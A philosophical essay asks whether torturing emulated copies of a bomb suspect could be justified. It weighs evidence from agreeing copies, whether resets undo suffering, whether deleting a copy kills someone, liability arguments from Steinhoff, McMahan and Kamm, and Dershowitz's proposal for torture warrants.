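Baliga and Ely find that small payments for small pieces of information can work even when the interrogator is free to change his mind. This works only if torture is banned, because otherwise the interrogator will stop paying and start hurting the suspect once he is sure the suspect knows something. The police might offer a copy running time in exchange for information, but the copy would have to believe that they could not torture it instead.

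### When two copies give the same answer

Copying does more to help the police recognise a true answer. Suppose they think it 50% likely that the suspect knows where the bomb is, and there are 100 possible sites. If the suspect knows, a copy names the true site 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random. If not, it picks any of the 100 at random. A single answer is then right about 31% of the time. It gives the police no evidence of whether the suspect knows, because a copy names a site either way.

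Now the police question two copies separately, and both name the same warehouse. If the suspect knows where the bomb is, the chance that both copies name the true site is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and the chance that both name the same false site is another 0.2%. If he does not know, the copies' guesses match 1% of the time. The two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, so the chance that he knows is now 36.2 / (36.2 + 1), or about 97%. The chance that the bomb is in the warehouse is also about 97%.

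This calculation assumes the copies make their mistakes independently. But an emulation is a computer program, so two copies that start from the same state and hear the same words at the same moments will give the same answer, unless programmers have built in random variation. They will match whether or not the suspect knows anything, so the chance that he knows stays at 50%.

Most pairs would fall somewhere in between. The table assumes that the second copy sometimes repeats the first copy's answer and otherwise answers independently.

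| Chance that the second copy merely repeats the first | Chance that the suspect knows, after a match | Chance that the named site is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 97% |
| 10% | 80% | 72% |
| 50% | 57% | 41% |
| 100% | 50% | 31% |

Even a 10% chance of repetition makes two copies that don't know the answer about eleven times as likely to match, so a match is much weaker evidence that the answer is true.

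The police could give each copy a different interviewer, room and set of questions. That would reduce the repetition, but the copies would still share everything in the saved state. If the suspect misremembers a house number, every copy will too. If he knows nothing and is frightened, every copy may name the central station because it is the first target that comes to mind. The Inquisition's witnesses were different people with their own memories of the same events, so agreement between two of them was better evidence than agreement between two copies would be.

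Because a reset copy has forgotten the earlier questions, an interrogator can run tests on it that would not work properly on a human prisoner. He can ask about things the police already know, such as where the suspect parked last Tuesday, to find out how often this man lies under pain. He can also mention a bridge to half the copies and a school to the other half, and he should ignore their answers if they follow the hints.

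Such tests matter because prisoners do say what interrogators want to hear. Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi told interrogators that Iraq had links with al-Qaeda, and the American government used his statements in its case for invading Iraq in 2003. Baliga and Ely quote Lawrence Wilkerson, a former chief of staff at the State Department, who said there were no such links and al-Libi had spoken only to make the torture stop.

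A copy archived before the plot would be an even better test, because it could not know where the bomb is. If it also named the central station under torture, the later copies' agreement on the station would be very weak evidence that the bomb is there. But to run this test, the police would have to torture a copy they knew could not know the bomb's location.

Police could also mislead themselves by running too many copies and keeping only the answers they like. If they run 100 independent copies of a man who knows nothing, there is a 63% chance that at least one will name a given site. Police who already suspect the stadium, and stop as soon as a copy names it, will wrongly think they have confirmed their suspicion. They should fix the number of runs in advance and count every answer. Provided the copies really did answer independently, at least three out of ten would name the same site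 about 99% of the time if the suspect knew, and about 1% of the time if he did not.

### A suspect who expects to be copied

In a world with emulations, a bomber would know that the police might copy him, and he could choose a false address in advance that every copy would remember. If all the copies that lie give this address, then when two copies match, there is still about a 98% chance that he knows where the bomb is, but only about a 68% chance that the address is right. Questioning more copies would produce both the true and the false address, and the police could search both. His organisation could mislead the police more effectively by giving him a false location that he believes, because every copy would then sincerely repeat it.

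A copy might also doubt that the interrogation is real. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional simulations that they cannot tell from reality at the time. When something strange happens, he expects them to suspect a simulation and to be especially loyal and reliable in case it is a test. A bomber's accomplices could test his loyalty in the same way, so a copy that wakes up in an interrogation room may think they are checking whether he would talk, and say nothing. The copy would still feel the pain, however, and if it thinks the whole scene is fake, it may see no harm in giving the real address.

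The simplest way for a suspect to prepare is to decide beforehand never to answer questions about the bomb. The police save that decision with the rest of his mind, so each reset restores a man who is rested and still determined not to answer. To get around this, they would need a copy archived before he made the decision. If he made the decision before he chose the hiding place, that copy doesn't know where the bomb is.

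Even if the suspect has decided not to talk, the police need only a few of his copies to give in. If 99 out of 100 stay silent, a thousand runs will produce about ten answers. Copies of a man who knew nothing might also occasionally name a place just to stop the pain, so the police would have to check whether the ten answers agreed and whether the copies had reached them independently. The police would also have tortured about 990 copies that told them nothing.

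## Whether a reset undoes the suffering

A defender of the ticking-bomb argument may reply that torturing those 990 copies did no harm, because the police reset each one afterwards. The saved file is unchanged, and nobody remembers any pain. According to Premise 5, the suspect's suffering is a lesser evil than the deaths. If a reset undoes the suffering, that premise is true almost whatever the police do.

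Torture causes pain and terror while it lasts. Afterwards it may cause nightmares, panic at the sound of a key in a lock, and an inability to trust anyone. A reset removes all the later effects, but not the pain and terror, which the copy has already felt by the time the police reset it.

Removing the aftermath is a real benefit. A man tortured for an hour may live with the consequences for forty years, and most of the harm may occur in those years. Lasting effects can also matter in law, since the 2002 Bybee memorandum used "prolonged mental harm" as a criterion. But even if an hour of torture followed by a reset is only a tenth as bad as an hour without one, a thousand such hours would do as much harm as torturing a hundred human beings for an hour each, and the usual ticking-bomb case involves torturing only one.

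The police could do four different things that all leave nobody with a memory of the pain:

| What the police do | New pain? | Aftermath? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture a man, then give him a drug that makes him forget | Yes | His injuries, and perhaps a fear he can't explain | The man |
| Torture a copy, then delete it | Yes, if copies are conscious | None | The saved state, if the police kept it |
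| Torture a copy, reset it and torture it again | Yes, every time, if copies are conscious | None | The copy as it was beforehand |
| Replay the stored states of an old run without computing them again | Probably not | None | The recording |

### The case for ignoring forgotten pain

Suppose a man who remembers nothing of last Tuesday learns that he spent it in agony. He accepts that he minded at the time, but he sees nothing to mind today, because his brain is exactly as it would be if Tuesday had been dull. No drug restores a human brain this exactly, but a reset does restore a copy exactly. Nobody could then tell from the copy's data whether the police had tortured it once, a thousand times or never.

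Medicine seems to support this view somewhat. A patient wrote to AskPhilosophers (2011), a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, about a colonoscopy under a drug that caused complete amnesia. An observer could see that the patient was in extreme pain, but the patient remembered none of it. Many people in that position would not be troubled by what had happened.

Some philosophers go further. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, describes writers who think a "double dose of amnesia" is as good as an anaesthetic. On this view, someone need not worry now about future suffering if he will have no memories of his life while he suffers and no memory of the suffering later. Parfit calls the claim controversial. An interrogator could not rely on it in any case, because the copy must keep the suspect's memories while it suffers in order to tell him where the bomb is.

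In Parfit's own example, the patient forgets the pain only after it has ended. He is in hospital for an operation that is safe but extremely painful, and he can't have an anaesthetic because he has to cooperate with the surgeon. Afterwards, the hospital gives patients a drug that makes them forget the last few hours. He wakes up and doesn't know whether he has had the operation. The nurse knows that he either suffered for ten hours yesterday or will suffer for one hour later today, but not which. In the patient's place, Parfit would be greatly relieved to learn that it was the ten hours, and he thinks most people would feel the same.

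Ten forgotten hours seem to trouble the patient less than one hour to come because they are over, and he would be relieved even if he remembered them. Parfit adds a version without amnesia, in which the patient remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long. Either he suffered for five hours and has finished, or he suffered for two and has another hour to come. Parfit would again prefer the longer ordeal that is over. A defender of torture therefore can't use the patient's relief to show that forgetting excuses the pain. If it were enough that the pain was over, the police could excuse the torture of a human being as soon as they stopped.

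A patient who still has an hour of painful surgery ahead will dread it, even though he knows he will forget it. Parfit compares him with someone who knows he is about to die and then learns that his death will be painful. The dying man will not remember his pain either, but the news is still bad. The police have to decide before the interrogation, when all of the copy's pain lies ahead.

*Old Age and the Preference for the Future*, a philosophy paper, describes a similar hospital case in which doctors give the amnesia drug to prevent after-effects such as post-traumatic stress disorder. That is a good reason to give it, but if the doctors had an anaesthetic that worked, they would use it rather than rely on the amnesia drug alone.

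William Rapaport, answering the colonoscopy patient on AskPhilosophers, recommended an example from Dennett (1978), *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain*. In it, a drug paralyses a patient who still feels everything, then makes him forget it afterwards. A surgeon could use this drug for years without a complaint. Rapaport called the drug fictional, but Dennett mentions in a footnote that anaesthetists do give scopolamine and similar drugs to cause amnesia. A prominent anaesthetist told Dennett that anaesthetists sometimes gave scopolamine to avoid blame when they thought a patient might have been awake during surgery. This use protects the doctor from a complaint but does nothing about the pain, and a reset would protect an interrogator in the same way.

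*Inverse p-zombies*, an online essay about consciousness and anaesthesia, quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that people under anaesthetic might feel everything and then forget it. If researchers found this was true of ordinary surgery, people would be horrified and hospitals would look for a better drug. Someone who thinks forgotten pain doesn't matter would have to say that the discovery gave them no reason to react this way.

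### Replaying a recording

Concern for the copy does have to give out somewhere, and a puzzle about emulation helps to find the place. It goes through five cases:

1. Someone seizes a man in the street, tortures him, and then restores his body and mind to exactly what they were before.
2. Someone scans the man's brain and runs the emulation through ten seconds of torture, over and over again.
3. Someone stores every state of that run on a disk, then loads the states into a computer's memory one after another, without calculating anything.
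4. Someone does the same with encrypted states, having lost the key.
5. Someone does the same, but with a random key as long as the data, so that what passes through the memory looks exactly like noise.

It is plainly wrong to seize and torture the man, even if he is fully restored afterwards, and plainly harmless to write random numbers into a computer's memory. Something that matters morally must therefore change between the two cases.

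Rerunning an emulation most likely stops causing new suffering when the computer loads recorded states instead of calculating them. When a computer runs an emulation, each state of the simulated brain produces the next, so a change in one state would alter everything that follows. In a replay, the computer reads each state from the disk regardless of the one before it. The man suffered when the computer first calculated the run. On this view, replaying the recording does not make him suffer again, just as showing a film of a beating does not hurt the victim again.

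This answer is strange because it makes whether a man is in pain depend on something that never happens. The computer's memory passes through the same states in the same order as before, and it would produce the same screams if somebody attached a loudspeaker. The only difference is in what the computer would have done if one of the states had been different.

The alternative view, that a sequence of states is enough for suffering, is worse. It implies that replaying a recording of the torture hurts the copy too, and it is then hard to explain why encrypting the recording would help. With a short key, only one decryption makes sense, so the disk still holds a record of a brain in pain. With a random key as long as the data, the same encrypted data decrypts to a tortured brain under one key and a happy brain under another, and nothing in the data makes either decryption the correct one. One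 could also lengthen the key gradually, and there would be no clear point at which the suffering stopped.

The police would have little use for a replay, because they could not ask it anything new. With 100 trillion synapses, one byte for each and a thousand states per second, a recording of one hour would also fill about 360 exabytes, or 360 million one-terabyte drives. It would take far less space to keep the copy's starting state and a record of everything it saw, heard and felt, and to calculate the hour again when somebody needs it. But that means running the emulation again, so an officer who thought he was watching a recording might be torturing the copy a second time.

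### When two runs are identical

The answer depends on whether an exact repetition of an experience adds anything to the first. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or share one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. If Unification is true, the officer's exact repetition has added no pain to the world.

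Bostrom argues for Duplication. On Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so the pain would be no reason against making the copy. He also points out that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever anybody does. On Unification, nobody could then cause any pain, because every pain would already exist. If Unification excuses an interrogator's repeated runs, it might therefore also excuse torturing the original suspect.

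Unification also has odd consequences for ordinary people. A person's brain might start producing experience at 10:32 one evening, because it entered a state no brain had been in before, and stop two minutes later, because it entered a state that had already occurred in another galaxy.

The only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom could find was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. In *One Self* (1990), Zuboff imagines two unconscious duplicates lying side by side while someone exchanges their bodies bit by bit. They don't seem to change places at any stage, but by the end they have. Zuboff concludes that one person has both bodies and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies that the exchange is no problem for Duplication, because at every moment there are two brains and an experience that goes with each, whether we say the brains have moved or have swapped their matter.

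The physicist Adrian Kent is more sympathetic to the idea that repetition adds little. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), he asks whether running the same good life many times on a computer would be worth any more than running it once. He takes seriously the view that the repeats are worth nothing, which he calls replication futility. He also finds it hard to escape the feeling that creating a billion identical emulations of one person would be less good than creating emulations of a billion different people. If somebody promised him an extra year of life and then promised to repeat that year exactly, he would be at most mildly grateful for the repetition.

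Kent's intuitions are about good lives and do not apply well to torture. A billion identical Alices seem disappointing partly because they lack variety, but variety does not make torture any better. Kent also mentions that it is unfair to give Alice so many lives while other people get none. In the case of torture, the same concern about fairness is a reason against repetition, because all the suffering falls on copies of one man.

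Someone who accepts Duplication could still discount the repeats. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one participant asks whether two identical streams of experience are worth twice as much as one, a separate question from whether there are two streams. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one. Anyone who agrees with them but cares less about the second run would need a reason why the same pain matters less when it happens again.

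An interrogator would gain little even if Unification were true. Identical runs give identical answers, so he has to change the questions to learn anything new. The copies then have different experiences, which count separately even under Unification. Suppose a thousand copies go through the same five minutes of pain before the first question, followed by 55 minutes that differ from copy to copy. Under Unification, the shared five minutes count once and the rest counts in full, for a total of about 917 hours, compared with 1,000 under Duplication.

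Kent argues that if exact repeats add nothing, near-repeats can add very little. But the near-repeats he has in mind differ in details such as a slightly altered shade in one spot of the visual field, or a subtly different emotion, with no further effect on the person's life. A new interviewer with new questions changes what the copy thinks about, fears and says.

If the police ran a copy on two separate machines in case one failed, they would double its pain. According to Bostrom, doubling each small component inside a single machine would not have this effect, because the two paths rejoin after every step and neither forms a separate brain.

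### A thousand hours

If a thousand copies each suffer for an hour, they suffer for 1,000 hours in all, or almost 42 days, and no copy remembers more than its own hour. One machine running at 1,000 times human speed would get through the whole series in an hour.

A defender can point out that nobody suffers through all 42 days. Long torture wears a person down, so its last hour may be much worse than its first. A reset prevents this, which is a fair reason to think 1,000 separate hours are less bad than 1,000 hours inflicted on one man. But a government that tortured a thousand different prisoners for an hour each could say the same, and nobody would accept that as a reason to count only one prisoner's suffering.

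The police also don't know whether copies feel anything. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that two beings with the same abilities and the same experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. If so, an hour of the copy's pain matters as much as an hour of the original's. Kent is less sure that copies have any experience. He thinks we have no firm facts about consciousness, and that it might depend on what a brain is made of as well as on how it works. If copies are not conscious, he presumes that they have no moral weight.

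The interrogation would not show whether the copy feels pain, because an accurate emulation will scream, beg and give up the address either way. The police cannot avoid this doubt by using a cruder model, because it would not contain the memory they are looking for.

One way to handle this uncertainty is to multiply the suffering by the chance that it is real. For a thousand one-hour runs, the expected total is 500 hours if there is a 50% chance that copies are conscious, and ten hours if there is a 1% chance. The total falls below the single hour the police might have inflicted on the original only if they are more than 99.9% sure that copies feel nothing.

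Most likely either all of the copies are conscious or none are, so the figure of 500 hours represents an even chance that the police will inflict 1,000 hours of torture. A demolition crew who thought there was an even chance that somebody was inside a building would search it first rather than count the risk as half a death and carry on. The police have no way to check whether the copies are conscious.

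These totals do not refute premise 5. If the bomb would kill 10,000 people and the runs would certainly save them, 1,000 hours comes to six minutes of torture for each life saved, and someone who decides by adding up harms may well accept that. If the bomb would kill ten people, it comes to 100 hours for each life. So even with resets, whether premise 5 holds depends on how many copies the police run and how many people they can save, and the police may be tempted to run more copies because each run is easy.

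### Whether deleting a copy kills someone

If ending a copy kills someone, the police have to count deaths as well as the pain considered so far. A reset raises the same problem, because it discards the copy's present state just as deletion does. If deleting a copy after an hour kills someone, so does resetting it, and a thousand runs that each end in a reset involve a thousand killings. If a reset only makes the copy forget an hour, then deleting the copy but keeping its saved state also loses only that hour, although the copy is no longer running.

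In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposes that deleting an emulation is at worst like damaging property as long as other copies exist, because somebody can restore it. He would count deleting the last copy as murder, because it destroys knowledge and experience that nobody can replace. He likes this rule partly because people can apply it without knowing whether emulations are conscious.

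Under this rule, the police could delete copies freely if they kept the saved state. If scanning had killed the suspect, deleting every version of him would be murder. But the rule concerns loss, and an hour of torture can be terrible without destroying anything that is hard to replace, so the rule doesn't settle whether the police may hurt a copy before they delete it.

Aaronson sees that backups raise harder questions. In his example, a climber makes copies of himself before a dangerous trip, comes home safely, and finds the copies an expensive nuisance. Aaronson asks whether destroying them would be murder, suicide or neither, and leaves the question open.

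Parfit's work on personal identity may seem to favour the police. As Kent explains it, Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the links of memory, intention and character between a person now and a person later. On this view, someone who is destroyed and replaced by two duplicates has not lost what matters and should regard this as about as good as ordinary survival. The saved state has all of the copy's memories except those of the last hour.

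But the two duplicates continue from the moment the person ended, whereas the saved state comes from before the interrogation. When the police delete the copy, nobody will carry on the thoughts it was having. Losing an hour this way may not matter much, since people lose whole evenings to drink or sedation and nobody treats that as a death. The loss matters more the longer the copy runs, and a fast copy could live through years of conversation in a single day.

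Hanson expects emulations to accept such endings routinely. He predicts that they will often make short-lived copies of themselves, which he calls spurs, to work for a few hours and then end or retire. The original agrees to this beforehand. The spur remembers agreeing, usually shares the aim of the work, and may think of its end as forgetting an afternoon. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a similar arrangement for inspecting private computers, in which a digital inspector reports whether it found a crime and then discards its memories of everything else it saw.

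The suspect's copy has not agreed to anything. It remembers being a free man or a prisoner, wakes up in an interrogation, and spends its only hour in pain for a purpose it opposes. It may also change more in that hour than a spur would in a week. A copy that has given up the address has betrayed its own side and may want above all to stay alive, while the saved version of the man would be ashamed of it. Restarting the saved version does not carry on that copy's hopes.

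A copy's consent to being deleted gives permission, and it is also evidence of how the copy regards its own end. If a spur says cheerfully that it will only lose an afternoon, that is some reason to believe it. If the suspect's copy begs the police not to delete it, that is some reason to think deleting it would kill someone. Even a spur might change its mind during its few hours, and then its earlier agreement would no longer settle the question.

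The police might seek consent by running many copies until one agreed. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably protect digital minds, particularly when someone has engineered it, as the police would be doing here. Even a copy that agreed to be ended would not have agreed to be tortured.

The police could pause and store each copy after its interrogation instead of resetting or deleting it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest keeping the saved states of early AI systems so that people can compensate them later, when it is safe to do so. The police could likewise offer the suspect's copies treatment and a decent life once the emergency was over. They would avoid killing any copies, but they would give up the main advantage of a reset, because after a thousand interrogations they would be holding a thousand traumatised men who remembered what the police had done to them.

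## Whether the copy can be held responsible for the bomb

Some defenders of torture base their case on premise 6 of the ticking-bomb argument, that the suspect is responsible for the threat, rather than on weighing pain against deaths. They hold that the bomber has lost his right to complain about being hurt, just as an attacker has when his victim fights back. This premise is hard to apply to a copy, which remembers planting the bomb but was created in a police computer after the bomb was in place. The writers in this debate had only human suspects in mind.

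### The argument from self-defence

In *Torture*, Steinhoff (2006) borrows an example from the philosopher Phillip Montague. A doctor who wants a heart patient dead swallows the pacemaker the patient needs. Surgeons can recover it in time only by an operation that will kill the doctor. One of the two will die whatever anyone does, and Montague thinks it should be the doctor because he is at fault, even though he is no longer attacking anyone. Steinhoff applies the same reasoning to a man who has hidden a bomb. Since most people would rather endure a limited period of torture than die, Steinhoff thinks that if the police may kill to stop a murderer, they may also torture to stop one.

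This argument hardly depends on how many lives are at stake. Steinhoff defends the detective in the film *Dirty Harry*, who steps on a kidnapper's wounded leg to find one suffocating girl. Steinhoff doesn't require torture to be reliable either. He imagines a man under fire whose only gun causes his attacker unbearable pain with every hit but stops him only once in a million shots on average. Steinhoff sees no reason why the man should give up even that chance for the attacker's sake.

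McMahan (2008), in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, defines the idea more exactly. A person is liable to a harm if, because of how he has acted, inflicting it on him to avert a threat he is responsible for would not wrong him. The harm must be necessary and proportionate. McMahan thinks a bomber could be liable to torture even if torturing him only saved one innocent person from equivalent torture. The bomber's child would not be liable, so torturing the child could be justified only if the stakes were enormous. McMahan also distinguishes liability from desert. Saying that someone deserves pain implies that his suffering is good in itself, and McMahan does not believe anyone can deserve torture.

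Allhoff's *A Defense of Torture* (2005) does not rely on responsibility in this way. It argues that torture is permissible in idealised cases under nearly every major moral theory. In one of its examples, a man is about to shoot two people, and a bystander can stop him only by shooting him. Allhoff favours choosing the option that violates fewer rights, which here means one violation instead of two. For Steinhoff and McMahan, shooting the gunman violates no right at all. This difference grows with the number of copies. If copies have rights, torturing a thousand of them counts as a thousand violations for Allhoff, but for Steinhoff and McMahan it counts as none if every copy is liable and the torture is necessary and proportionate.

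Frances Kamm also accepts that the police may sometimes torture people who are responsible for a lethal threat, but she is more troubled by the timing. In *Summary of Ethics for Enemies* (2014), she distinguishes harming a wrongdoer while he acts from harming him afterwards to help his victim. The philosopher Seumas Miller, reviewing *Ethics for Enemies* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that she suggests the problem is harming people after the act, whether or not the harm is torture. Miller replies that the bomber, though he has already planted the bomb, is still in the process of killing people with it, and that torture interrupts the killing.

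Miller contrasts the suspect with a contractor who plants a bomb for pay, knowing it will kill but not intending the deaths. The contractor keeps quiet only because he is afraid of his employer. His action ended when he set the timer, so torturing him would harm him after his act was over.

McMahan, Steinhoff and Kamm agree more about principle than about practice. McMahan wants the law to ban torture without exception, because governments would abuse any permission. In 2006, Steinhoff opposed making torture an institution but thought the law could reasonably excuse it in some circumstances. Kamm mainly discusses what is permissible in principle.

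### Whether the copy planted the bomb

If the copy is the same person as the bomber, it planted the bomb and is as liable as he is. This can't be quite right if there are several copies. If copies A and B are both the bomber, they are the same person, yet A may be talking while B stays silent in another room. A defender of the view can avoid the contradiction by saying that one man's life has branched and that the branches share everything before the scan, so planting the bomb is part of every copy's past.

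This makes each copy liable, but it also means that one man suffers all the torture. McMahan allows that a culpable person may have to suffer more harm than his victims would have, though the harm must be proportionate. A thousand hours of torture to save one kidnapped girl looks much harder to defend than the few moments in *Dirty Harry*.

Suppose instead that the copy is a new person who has inherited the bomber's memories. It seems to remember setting the clock, but somebody else set it. We don't consider a son guilty of his father's murders, even if he knows every detail of them. The copy does know where the bomb is, however. McMahan thinks that if a poisoner withholds the only antidote, the victim acts in self-defence by killing him to get it. Killing an uninvolved third party who had the only antidote and refused to hand it over would not be self-defence. The copy resembles the third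 party because it did not create the danger, though it behaves very badly by staying silent, and a court might jail a human witness for the same refusal.

A defender can answer that the copy is involved, because it wants the bomb to explode and keeps quiet for that reason. In Steinhoff's example, an armed mob is hunting a woman who can save herself only by throwing a grenade that will also kill the unarmed members cheering the others on. He thinks she is permitted to throw it. The copy might become liable by siding with the bomber, as the cheering members are by siding with the attackers.

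But the members of the mob chose to join it, whereas the copy woke up with loyalties that the police put there when they started it. McMahan describes a man who poses a threat only because somebody has drugged him into total suggestibility, and says that he bears no responsibility at all. The copy is less helpless than that because it can think, and human beings don't choose their upbringing either. If it has talked with an interviewer for three weeks, understands what the bomb will do and still refuses to help, it is responsible for refusing. Police who reset the copy after each session erase what it has learned and are always questioning somebody who has had almost no time to reconsider, so on this argument they have the weakest case for hurting it.

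Parfit argues that what matters in survival is the links of memory, intention and character, much more than whether the copy is strictly the same person. A defender of torture could say that responsibility follows the same links. The copy remembers choosing the site and still has the intention with which the bomber set the clock. In Miller's terms, it is carrying on the killing that the bomber began.

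There is a serious objection to the view that every copy is a new and innocent person. If that view were right, a murderer who had himself scanned, destroyed his body and carried on as an emulation would escape all blame by changing what he is made of. Few people would accept that, and making two copies instead of one should not help him either.

Parfit's claim is about survival, however, and someone can accept it while holding that only the person who did an act is responsible for it. Parfit also thought that the links come in degrees, and that a criminal who has changed enough since his crime may deserve less punishment. A copy has hardly changed just after the scan, but it may change a great deal if it lives through years of simulated time.

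Even if responsibility does pass to the copy, this case differs from the example because the police made the copy, whereas the murderer copied himself. McMahan argues for torturing the bomber on the grounds that somebody is going to suffer, and justice requires it to be the person who made this unavoidable. By starting a copy, the police create an additional someone who can suffer. If the original is alive in custody and knows the address, the liability argument applies to him. Officers who torture the copy to spare him need a different reason, such as the claim that a copy's pain is a lesser evil, which returns them to premise 5. The objection is weaker if the bomber is dead and only his copy knows the address.

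### Copies of people who did nothing

Suppose a hospital scanned the suspect in March and he joined the plot in April. A copy made from the March scan knows nothing about the bomb and has never wanted to hurt anyone. Yet if the copy and the bomber were the same person, the copy would be guilty of what the bomber did in April. The branching view avoids this conclusion because the two lives separated in March, and the continuity view avoids it because the copy doesn't remember the plot and never shared the intention. A defender therefore has to say which part of the suspect's life the copy shares, not just that the copy is him.

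The police might still want to torture the March copy to test the later copies' answers, but McMahan's argument would not justify it. He thinks a known terrorist has no grounds for complaint if the police torture him in the reasonable but false belief that he knows about another attack, because his own crimes led them to believe it. The March copy has committed no crimes, and the police know from the date of the scan that it cannot know the address.

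A copy scanned the night before the bomb was planted is harder to judge. It has chosen the cellar and built the bomb, but has not planted it and could still have changed its mind. It is responsible for the plan and, if responsibility passes to copies, shares the blame for the danger, because the bomber carried out the plan the next day. But it is less to blame than a copy that remembers planting the bomb. It would probably know the address, so it would be useful to the police.

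Suppose the person who knows the address is the bomber's landlady. She saw him carry a heavy case into a cellar, and she won't say which one because she is afraid of his friends. The police copy her mind. Neither she nor her copy is liable, so anyone who wants to torture the copy has to argue from the number of lives at stake, as they would to justify torturing the bomber's child.

On the new-person view, the landlady's copy and the bomber's copy both know the address and refuse to give it, and neither planted the bomb. Most people will still feel that hurting the bomber's copy is easier to excuse. They must be reacting to what it remembers and wants. Those memories and desires may be a reason to hold it responsible, or they may only make people want to punish it, which McMahan's distinction between liability and desert rules out as a justification.

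Changing the motives makes the feeling less reliable. The bomber's copy might be horrified by the plan after thinking about it, and stay silent only because it fears what the police will do to the original. It would then resemble Miller's contractor, except that the contractor actually planted a bomb.

### A prisoner who cannot fight back

Shue objects that the torturer attacks someone defenceless. Steinhoff replies with the example of an army that shells enemy trenches from beyond the range of the enemy's guns. The men in the trenches can do nothing about it, but no law of war forbids the shelling for that reason alone.

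But those men would fire on the advancing troops if they survived. Pomona College's *Shue on Torture*, a set of course notes, distinguishes being defenceless from posing no threat, and places the torture victim somewhere in between. He is not himself a threat, but he may be taking part in something threatening.

A copy is more defenceless than any human prisoner. A man under torture may die, which would end the interrogation, but the police can restart a copy. They control everything it sees and hears, and perhaps nobody outside the building knows it exists. It can only refuse to speak. It also does nothing to keep the bomb active, since the bomb would explode on time even if the police paused the copy for a week.

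The same is true of the bomber in his cell, since killing him would not stop the bomb. McMahan replies that a man who started a threat, and could stop it but will not, can plausibly count as still posing it. He adds that it doesn't much matter whether torturing such a man is literally defence, because the man is liable for having created the threat. Both points depend on the man having started the threat, so they apply to a copy only if planting the bomb counts as the copy's own act. If the copy is a new person, it is defenceless and not attacking anyone, so Shue's objection applies to it in full.

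### Who talks and who is betrayed

In "What's Wrong with Torture?" (2005), the philosopher David Sussman explains the special wrong of torture differently. Even when a man is determined to stay silent, his own pain and fear push him to speak. Sussman writes that the victim experiences himself as "simultaneously powerless and yet actively complicit in his own violation". Torture uses the man's feelings to turn his will against him, rather than destroying it as killing would.

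Steinhoff thinks this happens in any armed robbery, because the victim's fear makes him hand over his own money. He also imagines a dictator who orders a prisoner either to kill one of ten other prisoners or to torture one of them for two hours. If the prisoner refuses to choose, the dictator will kill all ten. The ten would surely prefer the torture, so Steinhoff doubts that torture is harder to justify than killing.

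McMahan accepts more of Sussman's argument. He is inclined to agree that, among innocent people, using somebody is worse than merely getting him out of the way, but he denies that this protects a guilty man. The bomber can avoid betraying himself by telling the police where the bomb is, which he ought to do anyway. He therefore can't complain if his refusal leads them to turn his will against him.

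Part of this reply applies to the copy, since anyone who knows where a bomb is ought to say so. But the landlady ought to say so too, and she is not liable to torture under McMahan's argument. The reply also depends on the claim that the person refusing is responsible for the danger. Without that claim, the objection to using people still applies, and it is especially strong here because the police created the copy only to use it.

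When a copy gives up the address, the original may be in another room and have said nothing. He has lost his secret and will probably go to prison. But nobody has hurt him, fear has not pushed him to act against his will, and he has not experienced himself as helping his captors. The wrong Sussman describes consists partly in that experience, so the original does not suffer it, even if he and the copy are branches of one life. He may be ashamed to learn how soon he would have given in. His better complaint is that the police took what he had chosen to keep to himself, which would also be his complaint if they had read his memory painlessly.

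The copy suffers everything Sussman describes, because its own pain made it give away a secret it had resolved to keep. Suffering this requires only a will and feelings of its own, so it doesn't matter who planted the bomb or whether another man shares its past. The copy has betrayed itself and its cause if it thinks of itself as the bomber, and even if it accepts that it is somebody new, it has still broken its own resolution and has also informed on a man it knows better than a brother would.

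## Torture warrants and the cost of repeated use

The example so far has involved one bomb, one suspect and one decision. A state that allows torture in such a case needs a rule, and officials will apply it many times, with much less information about each suspect than the example provides. Alan Dershowitz proposed that a judge decide each case by granting or refusing a torture warrant. He and his critics were thinking of human prisoners.

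### The case for asking a judge

Dershowitz (2004), in *Tortured Reasoning*, traces the idea of torture warrants to a visit to Israel in the late 1980s. The security service, Shin Bet, was putting suspects in dark rooms with foul-smelling sacks over their heads, playing loud noise, seating them in very uncomfortable positions and shaking them. When he condemned this in lectures, people of all political views answered with the ticking-bomb argument. He asked why, if that was their reason, they didn't limit force to that case and require interrogators to get a judge's approval first.

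He thinks democracies already torture in secret, and he predicts they would certainly do it to stop an attack with a nuclear or biological weapon. When he asks audiences whether officials would torture in such a case, almost everyone says yes, including people who think it would be wrong. He then argues that secret torture is worse than torture on the record, because nobody limits it or answers for it, and voters can't object to what they don't know about. He concludes that a state that is going to torture anyway should make its officers ask a judge for permission first. Judges are used to weighing security against liberty, whereas an interrogator's only job is to prevent attacks.

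Dershowitz's warrant would allow only nonlethal methods. *Torture, Civil Libertarian Style*, in The Harvard Crimson, quotes his example of sterile needles pushed under the fingernails. In *Warming up to torture*, Dershowitz says a judge could issue a preliminary warrant within minutes and review the case more thoroughly afterwards. He adds in HuffPost that senior officials would rarely approve extraordinary methods in writing if they knew the record would eventually become public.

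Dershowitz says that he opposes torture and wants less of it, but that if it is going to happen, a judge should control it. William Schulz, then head of Amnesty International USA, asked whether he would also favour warrants for police brutality and prison rape, since those happen anyway too. Dershowitz answered with "a heuristic yes", provided that the warrants would bring these acts under a judge's control. The answer is consistent, but it shows how much his argument depends on the prediction that torture will happen anyway. Most people would want the state to stop prison rape and would not accept its frequency as a reason to license some of it.

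### Whether warrants would mean less torture

Dershowitz can't see how a warrant could increase torture, since it only adds a stage of review. He is right about officers who would torture without permission, but a warrant would also give officers who now obey the ban a lawful way to torture. The overall effect on the amount of torture therefore depends on how many officers there are of each kind, and nobody has those figures.

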